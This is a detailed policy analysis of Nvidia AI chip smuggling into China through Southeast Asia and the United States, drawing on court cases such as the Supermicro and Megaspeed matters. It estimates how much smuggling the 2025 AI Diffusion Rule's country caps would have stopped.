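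Quartz reported in 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. These plans are less useful evidence because they suggest only that the companies expected to find a supply.

### What China could buy lawfully

Chinese companies have less reason to pay smugglers when they can buy good chips legally. Grunewald and Aird predicted in 2023 that smuggling would rise if the legal supply fell. At that time Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, slightly less capable versions of its leading chips. The United States blocked those sales in October 2023, and Nvidia introduced the much weaker H20 for the Chinese market the following year.

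China bought nearly $18 billion of H20s before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they supplied as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, more than its estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024. The $1 billion of smuggling that Wu and Olcott documented took place in the three months after the licence requirement cut off that supply.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the H20 ban encouraged smuggling. Nobody made a similar count for the months before the ban. The chip in greatest demand, the B200, was new, and Chinese companies would have wanted it even without the ban. The documented sales came to about 44,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, close to the quarterly average of 40,000 in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. But the $1 billion in documented sales was a minimum, and Epoch AI thought that changes in the controls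 explained part of the increase in 2025.

The United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, and black-market demand seemed to fall. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports to make companies less dependent on American technology. Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling had recovered.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved exports of some chips to China, including the H200, to case-by-case review on several conditions. The H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. A seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The policy covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which excludes the B200.

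This gave Chinese companies a legal alternative to smuggled H100s and H200s, but few of the chips arrived. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and the Chinese internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

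AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume, but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China.

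As of late November 2026, the incentive to smuggle remains strong. Chinese companies cannot legally import B200s, and their own government is holding up the H200s that the US would allow. American policy could also become stricter again. According to Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026), many lawmakers in both parties want tighter control of China's access to advanced chips.

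A fall in smuggling does not always mean the controls are succeeding. Selling China more chips might put smugglers out of business, but would also give China the computing power the controls are meant to deny it. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, China would gain almost as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers supplied through 2025.

These changes also complicate the case for a fixed cap. BIS set the default caps for three years, but demand for chips smuggled through Malaysia or Singapore could rise or fall within months because of decisions in Washington and Beijing.

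### Was the belief reasonable, and was it right?

The forecasts and later estimates are easiest to compare in numbers of chips:

| Source | Published | Year covered | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | October 2023 | 2025, if smugglers made a large effort | 5,500 | 150–200,000 |
| CNAS | October 2023 | Any year, if smugglers made a large effort | Thousands to tens of thousands | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
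| Grunewald and Fist | June 2025 | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

In January 2025 it was reasonable to believe that organised smugglers were bringing thousands of advanced chips into China each year, and probably tens of thousands. Several news organisations had independently uncovered the trade, and three deals alone involved 9,200 chips, far more than the tens or hundreds a year that CNAS had considered tolerable. The public evidence for more than 100,000 chips was thin and came from one founder's estimate and online advertisements.

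The belief was very probably true. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2024 is 66,000 chips, and investigators have since alleged much bigger schemes than any reporters had found by January 2025. The early forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is about fifty times the one Grunewald and Aird made in 2023, and above the top of their range.

Defenders of the caps can fairly say that they expected smuggling to grow and that it did. But BIS did not know the 2025 total when it wrote the rule, and part of the growth may have come from the H20 ban, which the next administration imposed. A few companies could also dominate the trade even if the total is large. The two biggest cases on Epoch AI's list account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in all the listed cases, though that may be partly because large schemes are easier to find.

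## Which routes the chips took and whether they shifted

Most of the smuggling that investigators have alleged so far ran through a few companies in Southeast Asia. That favours narrow remedies, unless smugglers can easily start again in another country when officials act against them. There is little evidence that controls on one region have already pushed the trade into another, though many people assume smugglers can move, and they may be right.

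### Singapore's invoices and Singapore's deliveries

Singapore came under suspicion partly because Nvidia billed so much of its revenue to customers there. According to its annual report, the share was about 18 per cent of $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. That is more than $23 billion, enough to buy far more hardware than a small city-state could plausibly install. In January 2025, American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter urging the White House to impose strict licensing on countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

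Very little of that hardware went to Singapore. Tan See Leng, then the country's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that products Nvidia delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue. He said the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipments into the country. According to Nvidia's annual report, the delivered share was under 2 per cent, and customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

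Nvidia books sales by the location of the customer it invoices, so a cloud company can buy servers through an office in Singapore, have them sent to Ohio, and still be counted under Singapore. The 18 per cent therefore measures how much of Nvidia's business passes through companies with a Singapore address, not how much is smuggled. A front company's orders would be hard to pick out among so many.

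The delivery figure is better evidence of where chips went, but one per cent of $130 billion is still $1.3 billion, enough to buy about 55,000 H100s at the price Anthropic used in its comments to BIS. That is more than the default cap would have allowed Singapore over three years.

The figure also covers only Nvidia's own sales. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which resell them in finished servers. A server that an American manufacturer ships to Singapore may therefore appear in Nvidia's accounts as a delivery to Taiwan. Singapore's investigators sought information about one such manufacturer, Supermicro, so some of the servers in the country's main criminal case may well have reached Singapore this way.

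### The Singapore fraud case

That case began with an anonymous tip that servers that might contain Nvidia chips were going from Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps further. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any foreign government.

Prosecutors in Singapore charged three people in February 2025 in a case involving about $390 million of servers. Hsiao's *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (2026) reported more charges in July 2026, and by mid-November prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The newest charges concern 917 servers that two companies allegedly bought from a third, Aperia International. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) says the 41 purchases took place between May 2024 and February 2025. At eight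 chips per server, a common design, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips.

The charges are mostly for fraud and money laundering, so prosecutors could win by proving that buyers lied to obtain the servers, without proving that any reached China. The publicly alleged route still ends in Malaysia, and the servers' final destination is unknown.

Epoch AI counts the Singapore case as about 15,600 H100s in its list of alleged diversions. It seems to have divided the value of the servers by $25,000 per chip, so the figure depends on the servers having held H100s.

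The case may also be connected to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had investigated a person who was then one of Megaspeed's key controllers. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Li Ming, one of the people charged in Singapore, allegedly helped build a network supplying computing capacity to Chinese customers. Those customers may have used the capacity remotely, in which case no chips would have had to move.

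### The Supermicro servers

The most detailed account of a smuggling route comes from a federal indictment in New York, which prosecutors filed on 17 March 2026 and unsealed two days later. They charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor with conspiring to send servers to China without licences. Supermicro is not a defendant.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. The defendants told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

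Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of them went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They also allege that Company-1 had far too little space to store or use what it ordered, and that most of the servers it bought on the defendants' instructions ended up in China.

As Company-1's orders increased, Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the two employees got the holds lifted, and that one of them arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data centre space. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to show inspectors.

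Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Unnamed sources identified it to Bloomberg as OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI programme. Bloomberg's article also ran in The Star as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Reuters said in *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report or reach OBON.

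If Bloomberg's sources are right, the largest case on record ran through Thailand, which would help explain why American officials included it in their 2025 draft licence rule.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or whether the other two defendants are guilty. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

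### Megaspeed

The allegations against Megaspeed began with a gap between the number of Nvidia chips it had imported and the number Nvidia found. The company imported at least 136,000 chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 until November 2025. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued servers containing about 86,000. Epoch AI included the missing 50,000 in its list.

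Megaspeed is suspected of bringing chips into Malaysia through its subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, and then sending some of them on to China. An incomplete inventory is much weaker evidence of this than a shipping record, because the missing chips may be in a warehouse waiting for a building to be finished. Nvidia has since said that it identified substantially all of the chips.

Nobody has announced charges against Megaspeed. The US Justice Department was still conducting a criminal investigation in November 2026, according to a New York Times report described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry said it had not "cleared" either company and was working with customs to find out whether they had re-exported any chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026).

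Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub for AI chips and whether local companies acted as proxies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Nineteen months in, the home minister called the investigation "very complex" and announced no findings.

BIS justified the Entity List decision by citing a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and the six other companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not say that they had diverted anything. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). That subsidiary already needed a licence to buy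 AI chips under the 2023 headquarters rule.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to carry out what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). An independent count could settle much of the dispute if Megaspeed publishes it with serial numbers and locations.

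Megaspeed's ordinary business makes the evidence harder to interpret. It is one of several Southeast Asian cloud companies that rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, which American rules generally allowed before November 2026. Its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts of capacity from the data centre operator DayOne, which is now ending the contract, according to *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026). Large purchases, Chinese customers and payments from China would all be normal for such a company even if none of its chips had left Malaysia.

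### Chips bought inside the United States

Some smugglers have bought chips in America and shipped them out themselves. A sale between two companies in Texas is not an export, so the seller needs no export licence.

In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the pair had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that probably reached China.

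In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company. The prosecutors alleged that the company had exported chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025, and that at least 20 of its shipments went to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 1,600 H100s.

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people from a third group, alleging that the group had used a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

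Together, the three cases come to about 3,500 H100-equivalents, or just over 1 per cent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list.

### How few companies were involved

Of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, the Supermicro servers account for about 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. That leaves about 30,000 for everyone else, including the smugglers whom reporters met in 2024.

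The two large cases appear to be separate. According to Epoch AI, Megaspeed was probably not Company-1, because Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia and from a different server maker. But the Singapore case may be part of the Megaspeed case, and if so, two networks would account for about 95 per cent of the list.

These shares depend on allegations that may be wrong or exaggerated, so the table shows how the concentration changes under less damning assumptions. The last row assumes that the $510 million of servers had the same mix of chips as the rest.

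| Assumption | Supermicro servers | Megaspeed | All other cases | Share of the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every allegation is true | 141,000 | 111,000 | 30,000 | 89% |
| Megaspeed diverted nothing | 141,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 82% |
| Megaspeed diverted nothing, and half the Supermicro servers reached China | 70,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 70% |
| Megaspeed diverted nothing, and only $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China | 29,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 49% |

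Company-1, an intermediary buying from one manufacturer, supplied at least about half of the computing power known to have been diverted, even under the assumptions that make diversion look least concentrated. A licensing officer who had refused Company-1's orders would have stopped that share.

Smuggling is concentrated at the point where chips leave lawful trade, and less so beyond the first buyer. Prosecutors described a "rotating cast" of brokers who moved servers between Company-1 and customers in China, and those brokers could presumably work for another supplier.

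Known cases probably overstate that concentration because large schemes are easier to find. A customer that orders $2.5 billion of servers without a data centre to put them in is more likely to attract notice than one that orders 200 chips. American prosecutors can also demand records more easily from an American manufacturer than from a distributor in Jakarta.

Barath Harithas of CSIS argued that smuggling was probably more common than people suspected. His paper *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divided the trade into four stages, from the first purchase to transshipment, and identified 11 tactics that smugglers might combine. The number of ways to smuggle is a reason to expect undiscovered cases, but it doesn't show how many there are.

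The market inside China offers some evidence of other sources. In their Financial Times investigation, Wu and Olcott often mentioned Supermicro's servers, but they also found Dell and Asus machines on sale, as Epoch AI notes. Those must have come through another scheme. Reporters found scores of dealers in 2024, but many may have bought from the same few importers, so this does not prove that there were as many smugglers. One Chinese reseller in the Financial Times investigation reportedly sold about $400 million of chips.

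If Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is right and every allegation on its list is true, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases would make up 38 per cent of all smuggling through 2025. Another 378,000 H100-equivalents would have come from schemes that nobody has publicly identified. Three or four more companies on Megaspeed's scale could have supplied that many, and so could several hundred small traders. Action against individual companies would work far better if the suppliers were a few large companies.

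Nearly all the computing power on the list passed, or allegedly passed, through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or an unnamed country in the same region. Investigators have looked hardest in that region, though they had good reasons to begin there. No case of comparable size has come to light in Europe, Latin America or Africa, where most of the countries under the January 2025 caps were.

### Did earlier controls push smuggling into Southeast Asia?

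A week before the caps were due to take effect, Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned officials they might end up "playing whack-a-mole". The United States had put controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because it feared diversion to China, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. If Washington now restricted Malaysia and Thailand, smugglers would probably move again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America. Officials would then need more controls, and might eventually return to something like the worldwide tiers.

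The order of events is consistent with the 2023 controls having pushed smugglers into Southeast Asia, but it would look much the same if the controls had moved nobody. Showing a shift would require evidence that smugglers had been using the Gulf or Central Asia on some scale, that this trade fell after October 2023, and that the same people or their customers then appeared in Southeast Asia. The main cases provide none of this evidence. No published account of the Supermicro, Megaspeed or Singapore case describes an earlier operation in Dubai or Almaty that had to move.

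There was also very little smuggling to displace. Forecasts Grunewald helped write in 2023 put the whole trade that year at a few thousand chips at most. If smugglers brought in 3,000, all through the Gulf, moving that trade to Malaysia would explain less than 2 per cent of the 169,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. Nearly all of the smuggling through Southeast Asia must have been new.

At least one Southeast Asian route may have predated the Gulf controls. Prosecutors say ALX Solutions' exports began in October 2022, a year before BIS extended its licensing requirements to the Gulf, but they did not date each shipment to Singapore and Malaysia.

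Prosecutors say that the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023. That month, BIS announced the controls on the Gulf and Central Asia, which could have displaced smuggling to other routes. The same rules also ended Nvidia's lawful sales of the A800 and H800 to China, which gave Chinese companies far more reason to pay smugglers, wherever they worked. Because the two changes came together, the scheme's start date does not establish which of them mattered.

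Smugglers might well have chosen Southeast Asia even if BIS had never restricted chip exports to the Gulf. Malaysia was building data centres so quickly that an order for thousands of chips would not have seemed odd there. The region is also close to China, has busy ports, and had brokers who already traded in servers.

A weaker version of the displacement argument avoids these objections. The Gulf states were also planning large data centres, so without the 2023 controls, some of the smuggling that developed in Malaysia might have developed in the Gulf instead. The controls would then have influenced where new smugglers set up, rather than making existing ones move. This seems likely enough, but nobody has tested it.

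The evidence of rerouting is stronger for Russia, because it includes both a sudden rise in a third country's imports and the onward shipments. After Western governments restricted chip sales to Russia in 2022, Armenia imported 515 per cent more chips and processors from the United States than in 2021, and 212 per cent more from the European Union. Armenia had no technology boom that could explain the increase, and it sent 97 per cent of these products on to Russia. The figures come from a BIS document that The New York Times described in 2023.

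Nobody has published comparable figures for AI chips. Customs categories mix AI servers with ordinary computers, and Malaysia's imports would have risen sharply even without smuggling as its new data centres opened. Smuggled servers may also enter China under a false description.

Russia's experience shows that traders can reroute chips within months when demand is strong enough, but it is an imperfect guide because most of the chips Russia wanted were small, cheap and available from many distributors. A rack of Nvidia servers costs millions of dollars, comes from a handful of manufacturers and needs a buyer who can plausibly claim to have a building for it. Someone moving 200 chips can probably switch countries almost as easily as the traders who supplied Russia, but moving 50,000 requires a credible cloud company and a supplier willing to fill its orders, which take longer to replace.

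But large networks may be able to change routes without starting from scratch. If Megaspeed was diverting chips, it could have shifted orders among its companies in four countries within weeks. In the Supermicro case, the alleged organisers worked for the manufacturer or alongside it, and they told Company-1 what to order. If routing chips through Thailand or Malaysia had become difficult, they could have looked for another company elsewhere to place the orders.

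Displacement may also be only partial. Suppose smugglers take 10,000 chips a year through Malaysia and a licence requirement stops 8,000 of them. If half of those are rerouted through the Philippines, smugglers still get only 6,000. The licence has reduced smuggling by 4,000 chips a year, though that is less than officials hoped. The comparison with whack-a-mole assumes that every chip stopped in one country gets out through another, and there is no evidence for that.

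The Carnegie Endowment article itself did not conclude that every Tier 2 country needed a cap. It proposed keeping the tiers but moving countries such as Poland, Portugal and Switzerland into the favoured group, because they "present low smuggling and governance risks". The proposal evidently did not assume that smugglers would move to any country available.

BIS has required licences for five countries since 19 November 2026, which could provide a better test of whether smuggling routes shift. If orders from new companies now rise sharply in India or the Philippines, but data centre construction there does not, the evidence that routes shifted will be much stronger. A few weeks of orders are not enough to tell.

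### Routes that the caps left open

If smugglers move easily, they could also have moved to places that the January 2025 rule did not cap. A front company in Tokyo or Taipei would have faced no national limit. It would have had to certify that it would not pass the chips on without permission, but a smuggler could have lied.

Grunewald and Fist's list of diversion routes included both Japan and Taiwan. The Supermicro servers also went through Taiwan, but this is weaker evidence of a gap in the caps than it seems, because they stopped at the manufacturer's own facilities and the declared buyer was in Southeast Asia. Under the caps, the sale would still have counted as a sale to the buyer's country. A scheme with a Taiwanese company as the declared buyer would be stronger evidence, but no such case approaches the Supermicro one in size.

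The American cases are clearer because Hao Global, ALX Solutions and the Janford group obtained their chips inside the United States and then shipped them abroad illegally. No limit on Malaysia's lawful imports would have stopped an American company from buying the chips or lying on its shipping papers.

Defenders of the caps can answer that these routes carried few chips. Tier 1 governments also have their own export controls, and in most of these countries police and prosecutors work closely with their American counterparts, so a smuggler would face more risk in Osaka than in a country with weaker enforcement.

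Nearly all of the known schemes date from a time when a company in Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok could buy as many chips as it liked without a licence, so smugglers had little reason to take the greater risk of buying them in Japan, Taiwan or the United States. If the caps had made Southeast Asia difficult, those places would have become more attractive. The reason for capping exports to Portugal is that smugglers might go there next, but some of them would probably try Japan as well.

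## What the caps would have done to the known smuggling schemes

Nobody ever had to comply with the caps, so the effect they would have had on smuggling has to be calculated from where each scheme's declared buyer was, how much it ordered and when. The calculation can't account for how smugglers would have adapted, and many of the figures come from allegations that no court has tested.

On those terms, the caps would have substantially reduced the two largest schemes and had little effect on most of the others. They would also have allowed a great deal of smuggling if smugglers could have spread their orders over several countries.

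### What came too early

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the caps, and much of the known smuggling happened before then. The Malaysian broker's order for 2,400 H100s dates from 2024, and the purchases in the Singapore server case ended in February 2025. In the Supermicro case, the best-documented shipments reached China in April and May 2025. Sellers would also have had until 16 June to complete deliveries already on their way.

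Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 159,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. If the 2025 chips arrived evenly through the year, about half of the two-year total came too early for the caps to affect it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to count exports against the caps from 13 January 2025 by adding up licences. Buyers in Malaysia and Thailand did not need licences until May, so it is unclear how the bureau would have counted the chips they bought from January until then.

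Servers with banned Nvidia chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced them to a Malaysian customer it had supplied in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Under the AI Diffusion Rule, that customer would have needed a licence for anything above the small-order limit of 1,700 H100s a year.

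No rule can stop smuggling that happened before it took effect, so timing is a weak objection to the design of the caps. It is fairer to test the design by supposing that the caps had applied from the start of each scheme.

### The two largest schemes under the caps

The caps measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), and a B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100. Epoch AI uses a different measure and counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the sizes below are slightly smaller than Epoch AI's.

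Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case, ordered about 80,000 chips, roughly half of them B200s. The order totalled 2.07 billion TPP, equivalent to 131,000 H100s. Bloomberg's sources place the company in Thailand. Under the default country cap, Thailand's entire allowance would have covered 38 per cent of the order.

Even the doubled cap for governments that gave assurances was too small, so Company-1 would have had to become a validated end user to get the rest. It could then have held up to 1.58 billion TPP by the end of 2025, still less than it bought, and would have had to open its sites to review. The organisers allegedly showed earlier inspectors dummy servers, so they might have tried to deceive these reviewers too.

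The chips missing from Nvidia's 2025 count of Megaspeed's servers come to about 1.6 billion TPP, equivalent to 101,000 H100s and twice Malaysia's default cap. Megaspeed denies that they went to China. If they did, and if Megaspeed had ordered all of them through Malaysia, the cap would have blocked at least half.

But Megaspeed also had companies in Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Soeriaatmadja (2026) reported in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* that police searched the Indonesian company after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips, and found none there. An order through that company would have counted against Indonesia's cap, not Malaysia's. Together, the default caps of Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia would have allowed 150,000 H100s, more than enough for all the missing chips.

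The two schemes and the smaller cases on Epoch AI's list add up to the equivalent of about 262,000 H100s by TPP. If each of the two large schemes had stayed in one country, the caps would have blocked at least 132,000, or half of the total. If Megaspeed had divided its orders among three countries, the blocked share would have fallen to about 31 per cent. Both schemes could have fit entirely within the default caps of five countries.

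This is still the best evidence for the caps. Even if officials had believed everything Company-1 told them, the caps would eventually have required them to stop approving its orders. A licence requirement without a limit would not have guaranteed that. A sceptical official could have refused the first order under either system.

### Smaller orders and American purchases

| Scheme | Where the declared buyer was | Size in H100s, by TPP | Share of one default cap | Known dates | Likely effect if the caps had always applied |
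|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Southeast Asia, reportedly Thailand | 131,000 | 262% | 2024–2025 | Slowed: at least 62% blocked in one country |
| Megaspeed's missing chips (disputed) | Mainly Malaysia | 101,000 | 202% | 2023 to November 2025 | Slowed: half blocked in one country, perhaps none across three |
| 917 servers sold by Aperia | Singapore | 7,300 | 15% | May 2024 to February 2025 | Slowed: licence needed, cap not reached |
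| Malaysian broker's order | Malaysia | 2,400 | 5% | 2024 | Slowed: licence or second company needed |
| Hao Global | United States | 1,776 | None | October 2024 to May 2025 | Untouched |
| ALX Solutions | United States | 1,600 | None | October 2022 to July 2025 | Untouched |
| Janford group | United States | 130 | None | Before November 2025 | Untouched |

It is not clear that the caps would have completely stopped any of these schemes. An official might have stopped one if they had realized the buyer's story was false, but BIS would have reviewed orders below the cap with a presumption of approval.

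The Malaysian broker needed 700 more chips than one company could have bought without a licence under the caps. He had already set up one shell company for his customer, and splitting the order with a second would have kept each company under the limit.

For small schemes, the conditions on the exemption might have mattered more than the limit. Buyers could not use the exemption for purchases through distributors, and Grunewald and Fist thought that most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the legal text of the exemption, also ruled out sales within a country. If Aperia sold its servers to other companies in Singapore, it would have needed a licence for each of the 41 sales.

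A separate exemption might have helped some smugglers. To protect supply chains, BIS let private companies outside Tier 3 receive chips without a licence if they were developing, making or storing them, and did not count those shipments toward any cap. The storage could be in an ordinary warehouse, so a freight company that repacked servers might have tried to pass as one. The chips still had to be meant for customers outside Tier 3, and the exporter had to keep records of what went in and out.

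The three American groups were already shipping chips abroad illegally, so the caps would only have given them more to lie about.

No other scheme in the table used a declared buyer in a Tier 1 country, but BIS would have learned less about such buyers than about buyers elsewhere. If a front company in Japan or Taiwan had promised not to pass its chips on, the seller would not have had to send BIS that promise until the company's orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. That is more than nine times what a company in Malaysia could have bought in a year without a licence.

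### Six million chips

The default caps allowed each Tier 2 country 50,000 H100s over three years. Digital Policy Alert counts about 120 such countries, which puts the total at six million. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the rule, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, defines Tier 2 as every country outside the other two tiers. By that definition, about 150 of the 193 members of the United Nations are in Tier 2, and the total is 7.5 million.

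Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, so even the smaller total was about nine times as large. If smuggling had continued at its estimated 2025 rate for all three years, it would have come to 1.44 million, less than a quarter of six million. At the top of the estimated range for 2025, it would have been 3.9 million, still below six million. The cap totals leave out small orders, validated companies and the allowances that governments could have doubled.

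The caps would therefore have limited how many chips smugglers could take through any one country, but left ample room for smuggling across all countries combined. Smugglers could have continued at the 2025 rate for three years by using the allowances of 29 countries.

Smugglers could not have used all of that room. An order for 50,000 H100s from a country with no large data centres would have looked implausible, and lawful buyers would have wanted some of each allowance. Suppose 20 countries could plausibly have placed orders that large, and lawful buyers took half of the chips. Smugglers could then have obtained up to 500,000 H100s over three years, or about 167,000 a year. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling for 2024 and about a third of its estimate for 2025. On these assumptions, the caps would have prevented much of the later growth in smuggling, though smugglers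 could also have used small orders.

The caps' effect on smuggling depends mostly on how easily smugglers can move to other countries. If they had stayed in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the caps on those countries would have limited them to a combined 200,000 H100s over three years, less than half of what they probably smuggled in 2025 alone. But in that case the United States could have capped only those four countries instead of all of Tier 2.

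### What lawful buyers would have lost

The default cap would have allowed a country about 20,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, drawing 24 megawatts, based on the performance and power figures in Anthropic's comments to BIS. Doubling that to allow for cooling and other equipment still gives less than 50 megawatts. Malaysia was on course to have about 3,500 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2027. Much of that was for ordinary computing, but under the cap unvetted buyers could have equipped only a small fraction of it with the latest AI chips.

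Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, which would have been 2.7 times Malaysia's default cap even if all of them had been H100s. If Nvidia is right that it has identified nearly all of Megaspeed's chips, the cap would mainly have restricted a company that was renting them out in ways American rules generally allowed. Defenders of the caps might not mind, because many of Megaspeed's customers were Chinese, but the benefit would have come from limiting remote access rather than from stopping smuggling.

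Steptoe wrote that the rule would have barred G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia from the large chip deals that President Trump was expected to announce in May 2025. It also calculated that about 320,000 H100s, the most a national validated end user could hold in 2027, would use 0.2 gigawatts of power. It compared this with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI data centres would add 68 gigawatts to world demand by 2027.

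That comparison makes the rule look stricter than it was, because it sets one company's limit in one country against worldwide growth. Ten national validated end users in Malaysia could have held 3.2 million H100s between them by 2027.

The burden on large lawful buyers would therefore have depended on how quickly BIS granted validated status and how many governments gave it assurances. A company that owned chips in a data centre run by someone else could use this route only if the operator also won validated status. Universal validated end users had to tell BIS about a new data centre 180 days before shipping chips to it. A big cloud company could have managed this inconvenience by planning ahead, but a small Malaysian operator without lawyers in Washington might have spent months waiting for approval while its competitors built data centres.

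BIS estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions, an average of fewer than seven for each of the 120 countries. That seems low, because sellers would have had to send BIS a certificate even for small orders.

Buyers who wanted no more than 1,700 H100s a year, including most universities and ordinary companies, would have lost little if they could buy directly from an exporter. The caps would mainly have burdened firms building large data centres in countries where the default cap was small compared with what the firms planned.

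### Whether scarcity would have kept chips in place

Defenders could argue that a cap deters smuggling by leaving a country with no chips to spare. A Malaysian cloud company that knows it cannot replace an H100 will want to keep it, and a broker looking for 2,000 of them will find few sellers.

For that to work, a chip would have had to be worth more in Malaysia than a smuggler could get for it in China. One dealer on Epoch AI's list sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, roughly twice what the manufacturer would have charged. Another got $230 million for 4,800 chips that would have cost about $180 million, a markup of 28 per cent. A cap would have had to raise the value of chips to lawful users in Malaysia by similar amounts, and by more if it also pushed up the price in China.

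The cap would also have had to keep new chips from reaching anyone willing to resell them. It probably would not have, because small orders would still have been exempt after a country had used up its allowance.

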